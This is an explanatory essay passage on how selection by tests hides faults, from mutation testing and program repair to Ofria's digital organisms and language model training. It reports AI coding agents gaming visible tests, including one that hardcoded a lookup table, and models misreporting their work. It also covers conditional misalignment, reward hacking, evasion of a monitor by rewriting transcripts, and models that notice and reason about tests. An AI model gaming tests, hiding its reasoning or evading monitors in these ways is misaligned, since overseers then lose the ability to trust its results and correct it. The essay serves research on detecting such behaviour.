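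The 2014 and 2018 results therefore concern different questions. The 73% figure is about whether mutants can reveal missing tests. The 2014 correlation is about whether a higher-scoring suite is more likely to detect a fault, whatever the reason for its score. Papadakis and colleagues tested whether the score adds any information once the number of tests is known. That question matters most to a researcher who wants to claim that one way of writing tests is better than another, since anyone can raise the score by writing more tests. For programmers, a comparison at fixed suite size may be too strict, because they usually respond to a surviving mutant by adding a test, and the comparison leaves out the benefit of the larger suite.

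The role of suite size may also depend on who writes the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests written by 11 language models. They used 318 faulty methods (a method is a named block of code) from Defects4J 3.0, which has 854 faults in 17 projects. The number of tests in a suite had little relation to its mutation score or to whether it detected the real bug. This doesn't directly contradict the 2018 result, because Papadakis and colleagues varied size by random sampling, while most of these models wrote around 10 tests per suite, with the number depending partly on the code.

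Zhao and colleagues found that mutation scores can help compare models when the code they write tests for is correct and the aim is to catch bugs that later changes introduce. The score doesn't help if the code already contains the bug. Researchers can score a test suite only if it passes on the unaltered program, because otherwise a failure on a mutant might have nothing to do with the mutation. A test that exposes an existing bug fails on the unaltered program, so researchers would have to remove it before computing the score.

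### Faults that look real and faults that behave like real ones

It seems natural to try to improve planted faults by making them look more like the mistakes programmers make. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, tested whether this works, using 592 real faults from Defects4J and four tools that plant faults in different ways. They measured how similar two faulty programs look by counting the short runs of code they share. To measure how similarly they behave, they compared which tests fail:

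similarity = tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the real fault)

If a real fault makes tests 1 and 2 fail, and a mutant makes tests 1, 2 and 3 fail, the similarity is 2/√6, or 0.82. It is 1 if exactly the same tests fail on both.

How much a mutant looked like the real fault barely predicted how similarly it behaved. The mutants that looked most like the real fault had an average behavioural similarity of 0.419, compared with 0.402 for those that looked least like it and 0.406 for mutants picked at random. The researchers also sorted the mutants into quarters by how much they looked like the real fault. For 58% of faults, the most similar quarter contained at least one mutant that failed exactly the same tests as the real fault, compared with 55% for the least similar quarter.

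In one of their examples, a programmer forgets to check whether a value is missing before using it. A tool that has learned from real bug fixes might reproduce the mistake exactly, by deleting the check. A simple mutation rule replaces the condition in the check with "true", so the program always uses the value. The two versions look different but do the same thing.

PiTest, a tool that applies simple rules, matched the behaviour of 65% of the real faults. A tool that reverses common patterns of bug fixes matched 76%. A neural network trained on about 787,000 real bug fixes matched 10%, the lowest share, but this comparison is unfair to it because PiTest made more than nine times as many mutants, which gave it many more chances of a match.

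These matches are also only as good as the tests. In the original Defects4J collection, 80% of faults had just one test that exposed them. Any mutant that makes only that test fail gets a perfect similarity of 1, even if it behaves quite differently on untested inputs. So although 70% of real faults had a perfect match from at least one tool, the study is better evidence that realistic appearance doesn't help than that those faults have mutants that truly behave the same way.

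### Mutants written by language models

Language models can plant faults that no fixed rule would produce. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes two systems that use them this way. LLMorpheus prompts a model to write varied mutants that resemble bugs. ACH, a system at Meta, uses one model to plant faults related to a particular concern, check whether they are equivalent to the original code, and write tests that catch them. The paper uses mutants from fixed rules so that the planted faults do not depend on any of the models it evaluates. This is a sensible precaution because a model that writes both the faults and the tests might overlook the same things in each.

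*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) adapts language models to generate mutants, using examples that are coupled with real bugs, meaning that at least one test that exposes the real bug also kills the mutant. This selects examples by behaviour instead of appearance, an approach that the results of Ojdanic and colleagues support. However, the models learn from bugs that people have already found, so kinds of bugs missing from the record may also be missing from the faults the models plant.

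*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) compared models that were given the existing tests before writing a mutant with models that were not. Models given the tests were more likely to produce faults that those tests missed. When the researchers ran a larger set of tests on these faults, typically only about 10% to 30% of the larger set detected a given fault, and the figure was similar whether or not the model had been given the original tests. Access to the tests apparently helped the models evade those particular tests without making the faults subtler in general.

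The form of such a mutant depends on the tests, so it is not a passive fault. It still differs from a fault shaped by training, because the model generated it once and further testing won't change it. But it shows that a detection rate can fall because whoever planted the faults knew the tests, even if the faults are no harder for other tests to find.

A few of the planted faults went undetected even by the larger set of tests. One exercise asks how many times one piece of text occurs in another, and none of its tests tries an empty piece of text, so they missed a planted fault in how the program handles that case. The researchers had to examine it themselves to establish that it was actually a fault.

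### Planting faults in neural networks

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the code that determines what the program does. A neural network gets much of its behaviour from training, so researchers can plant a fault either by altering the data or the training code before they train the network, or by training it correctly and then altering the finished network. Until recently, very few researchers had tested whether either kind of mutant, as these deliberately faulty versions are called, behaves like a network with a real fault.

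Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared both kinds with 86 real faults. Of these, 19 were in the training data, such as wrong labels, and 67 were in the training code, such as an unsuitable setting for how fast the network learns. The four public collections they used listed 221 faults, but many would not run, lacked data for evaluation or were otherwise unsuitable. In an earlier study that they cite, researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the faults reported on two popular programming sites.

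Training involves chance, so two networks trained with identical code can make different mistakes. The researchers therefore trained each version five times. For each test input, they recorded how often the faulty network got it wrong when the correct one got it right. If m is this share for a mutant and f is the share for the real fault, their two measures, summed over all test inputs, are:

coupling strength = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m

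similarity = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

For example, three inputs might have m values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and f values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. Adding the smaller value for each input gives 0.6, adding the larger gives 1.6, and the mutant's values add up to 1.0. The coupling strength is therefore 0.6/1.0, or 0.6, and the similarity is 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38. The similarity is lower because it also counts the third input, which exposes the real fault but not the mutant. Both measures are needed because a real fault that ruins the network completely would give every mutant a coupling strength of 1.

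Mutants planted before training were more realistic on both measures. They matched or outscored mutants made by altering a trained network on coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults, and on similarity for 64. They also take far more computing time, since each one requires new training. Other studies that Ahmed and colleagues cite found that altering a trained network was about 61 to 150 times faster.

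The comparison included only one tool of each kind. The tool that plants faults before training used rules based on studies of real faults. The other tool discarded altered networks whose accuracy fell too far, which may have removed some that resembled the more damaging real faults. So it isn't clear how much of the first tool's advantage comes from planting faults before training and how much comes from these design choices.

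Researchers usually create model organisms by training too, which is mildly encouraging if the advantage comes from training. But the faults in this study were mistakes in data and code that made small networks misclassify inputs. Ahmed and colleagues also had a corrected version of each network and knew the right answer for every input, and no comparable collection exists for misalignment.

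## Faults shaped by tests in program repair and simulated evolution

The real faults in the software studies were mostly accidents that the tests did not shape, but automatic program repair can produce faults that depend on the tests. A repair tool searches for a change that makes a faulty program pass all its tests, so any mistake in the change is one those tests don't detect.

A program repair tool starts with a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be at fault, based on which ones run during failing tests. It then alters a suspicious statement, perhaps by deleting it or copying in code from elsewhere in the program, and runs the tests. If all the tests pass, it outputs the change as a patch. Otherwise it tries another change. GenProg, the best-known early tool, searches for patches by simulated evolution, in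 which candidates that pass more tests are more likely to supply material for the next batch.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers ran GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order.

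### Patches that pass and are wrong

In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2016) ran three repair tools on 224 bugs from Defects4J. The tools found 84 patches for 47 of the bugs, and every patch passed all the tests for its program. The researchers then compared each patch with the developers' own fix and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. They left 12 undecided because they didn't know enough about what the code was for. Even if all 12 were correct, only 27% of the 84 patches would be correct. The researchers had written all three tools themselves, so they had little reason to judge the patches harshly.

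One program repair tool can only remove code or skip it. When such a tool finds a patch that passes the tests, the tests probably don't check what the removed or skipped code did.

GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 out of 105 defects in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that GenProg's patches were correct for only 2 of them. Much of the difference came from a mistake in the original evaluation: some of its scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. But most of the patches that did give the right output were wrong too. Of 110 such patches, 104 amounted to deleting some of what the program did, and some removed important safety checks.

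Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

A search can easily end in a wrong patch if many more edits pass the tests than are correct. Suppose one of a tool's possible edits is correct and ten others pass by removing something nobody tested. If the tool tries edits in random order and stops at the first that passes, it has a 1 in 11 chance of finding the correct one. Better tests would eliminate the other ten, but the tool would still have to find the correct edit. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on those defects, it produced no patches. Either GenProg could not make a correct edit, or its search was too inefficient to find one.

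Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, judged repairs with tests that the repair tool had not used. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from students in an introductory course. Each assignment had two sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the requirements and one generated mainly by software from a model solution. In the main runs, the repair tool GenProg used the instructor's tests to look for patches for 778 of these programs and found them for 466. The median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. If a program had already passed most of the instructor's tests, patching it was at least as likely to break something as to fix it.

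The students' own fixes were also too narrow, although the students saw only how many of the instructor's tests they passed. Evidently a score is enough to lead people to write such fixes.

In one example, a program should return the median of three numbers. One student's attempt failed only one of the generated tests, with inputs 2, 0 and 1. Using the generated tests, GenProg found a patch that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. This gives the right answer for 2, 0 and 1, and no other generated test has a second number smaller than the first. The instructor's tests include 6, 2 and 8, for which the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The student's original passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version passed five.

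### Why the original tests cannot judge a patch

A repair tool discards every candidate patch that fails a test, so any patch it outputs will pass those tests, whether or not the patch is correct. The ratio of pass rates in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and running the tests again doesn't change the odds that the patch is correct. The tool already used the information from those tests during the search, when they eliminated other candidates.

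A mutation score doesn't measure how well a set of tests detects faults in patches that were selected for passing those tests. The tests might kill 80% of mutants and still detect none of the faults in the selected patches, because every one of those patches passed.

The repair tool did not use independent tests to choose the patch, so a wrong patch can fail them. Suppose 15% of patches are correct, the share among the 72 that Martinez and colleagues could classify as correct or incorrect. If an independent set of tests passes every correct patch and 40% of the wrong ones, a patch that passes has a 31% chance of being correct. Independent tests can still have the same gaps as the original ones, particularly if the same person wrote both. And if developers feed the results back into the repair tool, those tests start to shape the patches too.

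### AI-written code that passes its tests

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and revise code with little supervision. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that used the same features in combination, as the written specification required. Most agents got nearly perfect scores on the visible tests, but one of them, Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

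In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for each visible test, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up each input and returned the stored answer, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, an agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the program managing the search kept the lookup table because it passed more of the visible tests.

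Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the visible and hidden test scores to optimizing for the visible tests. That is too strong, because combining features is also harder than getting each to work alone. Even the genuine compiler scored ten points lower on the hidden tests.

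*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared agents that could run the tests for their task with agents that could not. Two agents had to rebuild an interactive table as a library, meaning code that other programs can reuse, and 222 tests checked the table's behaviour on a demonstration page. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not how the tests worked. The agents used the tests in eleven of these runs, and all eleven ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing.

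To confirm this, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that did nothing. In one of the seven runs, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. When they did the same in a run where the page used the library, 12 of the 29 failed. This is effectively mutation testing, and the first result shows that the tests were not checking the library. The experiment covers only one task, but agents without the tests never made this mistake, so it is better evidence than *SpecBench* that access to tests changed the form of the faults.

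Wrong code can also pass a test that its author never saw. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-examined 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents on a benchmark of real software issues. The patches had passed the benchmark's tests, which are hidden from agents, but stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%).

Revising code until it passes a test may increase the share of passing patches that fail other tests. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, had a language model write patches and tests for the same issues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test on the first attempt, and 50 of these (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests. They then had the model revise the patches that had failed the generated test, or sometimes the test itself. Another 22 passed, and 14 of these (64%) failed the benchmark's tests. Some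 of the increase is probably because the remaining issues were harder. Both models they used are now old.

Newer agents still make mistakes that their own tests miss. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) evaluated ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found that they tended to submit work once the tests they had written passed. Those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. An agent that misunderstands a request can put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test.

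### Ofria's digital organisms

Selection can also produce a fault that appears only outside the test. In 1993, Charles Ofria helped create Avida, a platform for studying evolution with small programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. These "digital organisms" receive extra processor time for performing tasks such as adding two numbers, which makes them replicate faster, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*.

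Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, separately from the benefits of performing tasks. According to Lehman and colleagues, he therefore tried to stop replication from getting faster. Whenever an organism mutated, the system stopped to check how fast the new version copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that outpaced its parent there. Replication rates in the population stayed constant for a while, then started to rise.

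Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate faster in the main population.

Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal "playing dead" in front of a predator. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but it suggests an organism that knows it is in danger and pretends. The selection rule explains the result without that:

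| Faster than its parent in the test | Faster than its parent in the population | What happens to the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The system deletes it |
| Yes | No | The system deletes it |
| No | No | It stays but gains no advantage |
| No | Yes | It stays and spreads |

Mutations only had to produce an organism of the last kind by chance, and selection then made such organisms common. An organism could "recognize" the test inputs just by having some instructions that gave a different result for those numbers. The leaky email agent in Baum and colleagues' example benefits from a similar combination.

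Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, without needing to respond differently to the two environments. Since the system ran the test when a mutation occurred, one lucky pass was apparently enough for the mutant and its exact copies. Only about one in a thousand such mutants would have passed ten independent tests.

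In the end, Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The account comes from a collection of anecdotes chosen for being surprising, so it is good evidence that selection can produce this behaviour but little evidence of how often it does.

### When people design the response

Volkswagen deliberately produced a similar result with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. Under emissions law, such a component is a defeat device. Ferrara recounts that researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found that they differed from the test results, which led the US Environmental Protection Agency to act in 2015.

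Ferrara's version for AI has three conditions. Some property of the input must distinguish tests from ordinary use, the system's behaviour must depend on that property without anyone disclosing it, and the system must do better on the test's stated criterion as a result.

Ofria's first group of evasive organisms meets these conditions, and so does the lookup-table compiler, which works only on inputs it has stored. The organisms that performed tasks at random do not meet them, because they behaved the same way in both environments. A patch that deletes an untested function doesn't either, since the function is missing during the tests too. A tester can find that fault with any test that uses the function, but a defeat device is harder to find because it may respond to a new test as it did to the old one.

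| | What did the selecting | Whether anyone intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| Program repair | A search that kept changes which passed the tests | No, the developers wanted a correct program |
| Ofria's organisms | Deletion of mutants that were fast in the test, and faster replication outside it | No, Ofria was trying to prevent it |
| Vehicle defeat devices | People who chose how the vehicle would respond to a test | Yes |

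Investigators of a defeat device can look for its designers and records of what they wanted, but anyone investigating a repair tool or a digital organism has to look at what the selection rule rewarded.

In both unintended cases, someone improved the test. Ofria's population, which was still mutating and replicating, then found a new way to pass, but GenProg did not. A language model that developers keep training after they change a test is more like Ofria's population because it is still changing, though whether it finds another way to pass depends on what the training rewards and what the model can learn.

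## Experiments on how training changes visible misalignment

If a language model stops showing an unwanted trait after more training, the training may have removed the whole trait or only the part that tests reach. Experiments published since 2025 include both outcomes, sometimes in the same model. They also show that a trait can stop being visible for reasons other than the one that explains GenProg's patches and Ofria's organisms.

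In those cases something rewarded candidates for passing a test, which selects against detectable traits. Training data can have a similar effect without any test. If every example of good behaviour comes from ordinary conversation, a model may learn to behave well in conversation but keep misbehaving elsewhere, so the data narrow the trait instead of removing it. A model can also drift, meaning its behaviour changes as a side effect of training for something else. Developers can prevent selection by keeping their tests out of training, but this doesn't prevent narrowing or drift.

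### Good examples mixed with bad ones

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied remedies for emergent misalignment, the spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour. Several of them had helped discover this effect a year earlier, on a team that fine-tuned models, or trained existing models further, on a small, chosen set of examples. The examples taught the models to write insecure code without warning the user, but the models then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

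One proposed remedy is to dilute the insecure code with good examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it in various proportions with ordinary, helpful chat and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. They also asked the same questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. This made the prompts look like the coding data, though the questions still had nothing to do with code. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

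| Insecure code in the mixture | Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | Standard | At most 0.4% | At most 2.1% |
| 20% | Coding-style | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding-style | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Even when only a tenth of the examples were good, both models looked almost entirely aligned on the standard questions. But models trained on a mixture with just 5% insecure code showed some misalignment when the prompt used a coding-style template. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues, often ones resembling the training data. With the template in the prompt, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects far from programming.

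For an auditor, the choice of prompt matters much more here than the number of questions. With the GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code, ten questions under the coding-style prompt have a 94% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer, while ten standard questions have at most a 4% chance. These figures assume that every answer has the average chance of being misaligned.

Certain questions also showed an odd pattern that doesn't appear in the averages. Misalignment under the coding-style prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, then fell as the share rose further. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models at three of the proportions to check that this wasn't noise, and the pattern held.

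A topic can also serve as the cue. Another experiment used only recipes as training data. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. It also did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal the misalignment either.

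These results show narrowing by data. The models learned by imitating examples, and nothing rewarded them for evading a test. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples in two ways at once, by shifting its behaviour in general and by learning a habit tied to cues such as a code template. Training on good examples of ordinary chat counteracts the general shift but does little to remove a habit that only code-like prompts trigger. The standard questions look like ordinary chat, so they test the model in the same situation that the good examples covered.

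### Good examples added afterwards

Developers who discover that a model is misaligned may train it further. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on only insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. After all 10,000 chat examples, the rate of misaligned answers was near zero on the standard questions and 0.41% under the coding-style prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

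A rate of 0.41% is only about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, from eight questions with 100 answers each across three training runs. Two of the eight questions account for much of the misalignment. An auditor who happened to use the right prompt 100 times would have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

Dubiński and colleagues present this as a model that passes standard tests while remaining conditionally misaligned. That is right, but the later training also removed most of the triggered misalignment. Under the same prompt, the models trained on a 90% mixture gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time. If the models trained only on insecure code started at a similar rate or higher, less than 2% of their triggered misalignment survived. The good examples were ordinary chat, so good behaviour evidently carried over to prompts that looked quite different. (These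 are rates of bad answers within a model, so they don't give the repair share, which counts models.)

It isn't clear why adding good examples afterwards worked so much better than mixing them in. Perhaps the insecure code in a mixture keeps reinforcing the habit until training ends, whereas later training on chat alone lets it fade. Either way, the data again narrowed the misalignment, since neither stage of training scored the model on whether it looked aligned.

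### Bad examples with an excuse

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which leaves the bad examples in place and adds an instruction that makes the behaviour acceptable. For example, they might tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, then drop the instruction before release. They hope the instruction will account for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns less from it about how to behave in general.

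Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation instruction can become a cue. They trained models on about 3,000 harmless examples plus 90 in which the model answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler might have. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual formatting as the 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation.

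Instructions that differed from the original could also bring the Hitler persona back. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters did so at substantial rates, although the effect varied a lot between training runs. With a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording brought the persona back. An auditor who knew about the inoculation might try the original instruction, but would have trouble guessing which others work.

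Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching showed a similar pattern. The original research found no broad misalignment in such models. When Dubiński and colleagues added a classroom explanation like those in the training data to their questions, they found a misalignment rate of 7.1% in GPT-4.1 but only 0.3% in GPT-4o.

The effect can be weaker when training looks more like what AI companies do. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. Under that exact instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the eight open-ended questions were misaligned when it had trained on answers it wrote itself, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's answers. The same change did not reduce misalignment in Qwen3-32B.

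Dubiński and colleagues also report that adding written reasoning to the training examples cut the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. They think the reasoning works as a longer excuse for the behaviour. However, training on only the final answers from those examples cut the rate to 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps the format of the examples.

All of this is narrowing by data. Here the developers cause it deliberately, using an instruction that gives the model a context to which it can tie the bad behaviour. These were also small experiments in which models learned by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning.

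### Reward hacking in production-like training

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning in a 2025 study that Dubiński and colleagues discuss at length. They started with models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and had also become misaligned in other ways. The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment fell to zero on tests that looked like chat, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, where a model acts with tools over many steps.

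Misalignment disappeared in the kind of situation that the training prompts covered and persisted in the kind they left out. This pattern fits narrowing by data better than selection for misalignment that the grader misses, though such selection is possible in principle because this kind of safety training rewards answers that look good to a grader. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training worked better, as one would expect if coverage was the problem.

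The same study found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The researchers tested the models without the inoculation instruction, so these figures don't show how the models would have behaved if the prompt had included it or something similar.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the main effect with open models, because outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's training. It put three loopholes into a set of very hard coding problems. When researchers told the models about the loopholes and asked them not to exploit any, the models generally learned to do so anyway. But broad misalignment was inconsistent. In one of the worst cases, a model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of a scenario that allowed it, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of simple open-ended questions. So reward hacking can spread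 into other misbehaviour outside Anthropic, though how far seems to depend on details not yet identified. The replication concerned how misalignment arises, so it provides little evidence about the 70% that survived safety training.

The team also came across a way that training can hide reward hacking. Some runs included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which developers often use to keep training stable. The models in these runs still exploited the loopholes, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A likely explanation is that the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged mentioning it. Although nobody had graded the reasoning, the penalty selected against a detectable trait by favouring models that cheated without saying so.

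### Graders that could see the reasoning

Many developers monitor a model's written reasoning but try not to reward or penalize it, in case the model merely learns to leave out its plans. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied another kind of monitor, a lie detector, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They found that training with one can produce either honesty or deception that the detector misses, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training settings.

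Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which the model rewrote transcripts of reward hacking that Anthropic's monitor reliably caught, to make the hacking less noticeable. When the model had one attempt, the monitor caught the hacks less often, but the detection rate never fell below the level at which Anthropic would treat the problem as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's explanations, the detection rate fell below that level for about 40% of the hacks. This process selected against detectable traits, but it changed only the transcripts and not the model. Anthropic considers the version with repeated edits unrealistic because the company does not train against this monitor.

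However, in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's written reasoning. The error affected office work, tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and maths problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know how much the training error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have made the model better at keeping secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without giving itself away. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when its written reasoning was long, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The error is a possible but weak explanation, because Opus 4.6 had trained with the same error and Mythos Preview is also much more capable. The error could have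 selected against reasoning that looks bad, but nobody has shown that it did.

OpenAI made a similar mistake, which it discovered after building a system to search past training runs for graders that had seen the model's reasoning. The best outside assessment is *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that read a draft of OpenAI's findings and asked for changes before publication.

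OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. It compared scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning, and they were about as similar as scores from two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected. This is the closest to a controlled experiment, but OpenAI did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

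Redwood Research calls this "moderately strong evidence" that the accident did not significantly damage monitorability, because a large effect would have shown up. The comparison might still miss a small effect on the grader. For instance, if two blind graders with different instructions disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of scores.

Redwood describes one kind of damage that OpenAI's evidence would miss. Suppose power-seeking goals appear in a model's reasoning in 0.1% of the episodes where the grader can see it, and the model gets a lower score each time. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would happen in about 15 episodes per million. (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to leave out those goals while the rest of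 its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability measure would not change.

Fifteen in a million is still a lot of text in training runs this large. Redwood guesses that one run might involve ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, in which case the fraction would come to 150 million tokens. OpenAI pointed to experiments in which more grading had not changed various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but notes that a model might learn to drop rare mentions of bad goals at a different speed.

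Redwood's reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised, and puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such mentions at perhaps 3%. Even if they did, their reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt at something damaging, and the main loss would be early evidence of misalignment. The reviewer also says the published evidence wouldn't convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

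The two accidents therefore created the conditions for selection against detectable reasoning, but no effect was measured. Redwood suspects that other routes may matter more. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Training on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning, even if no grader sees that reasoning.

Anthropic also tries to avoid a slower form of selection, in which developers keep adjusting training until their tests come out well. It keeps its audits and monitors out of training. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, developers build a separate, simple test that reproduces the problem and use it to develop a fix. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the simple test nor the audit or monitor that revealed the problem.

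For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalized behaviour such as taking permissions nobody had granted. These tasks gave no reward for completing the work, so a model got no reward for breaking the rules undetected. That removes the advantage the leaky email agent had in Baum and colleagues' example. Anthropic did not report how well these measures work compared with simpler ones.

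### Models that notice tests

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how its o3 model came to notice tests. It covered a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of these tests were part of its training.

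OpenAI also tracked a broader habit that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade, reward or monitor it. Metagaming became more common in tests of both capability and alignment. In one test it grew steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also developed its own terms, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be judging it.

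With respect to the alignment tests, this is drift. OpenAI suspects that thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward on many tasks. If so, training favoured the habit for that reason, and the model carried it into tests it had never seen. The habit did not make o3 reliably better behaved. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

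OpenAI then compared o3 at the end of this stage with the released version, which had been through alignment training:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1%, 58.3% | Not given |
| Questions where a high score would block the model's release | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Records that the model is under pressure to falsify | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

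The last row may show a success, or o3 may have kept thinking about the test without writing it down. In the second case, training would have selected against the detectable part of the habit. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell which happened. The middle row is easier to interpret because both figures rose and the model was plainly not hiding everything.

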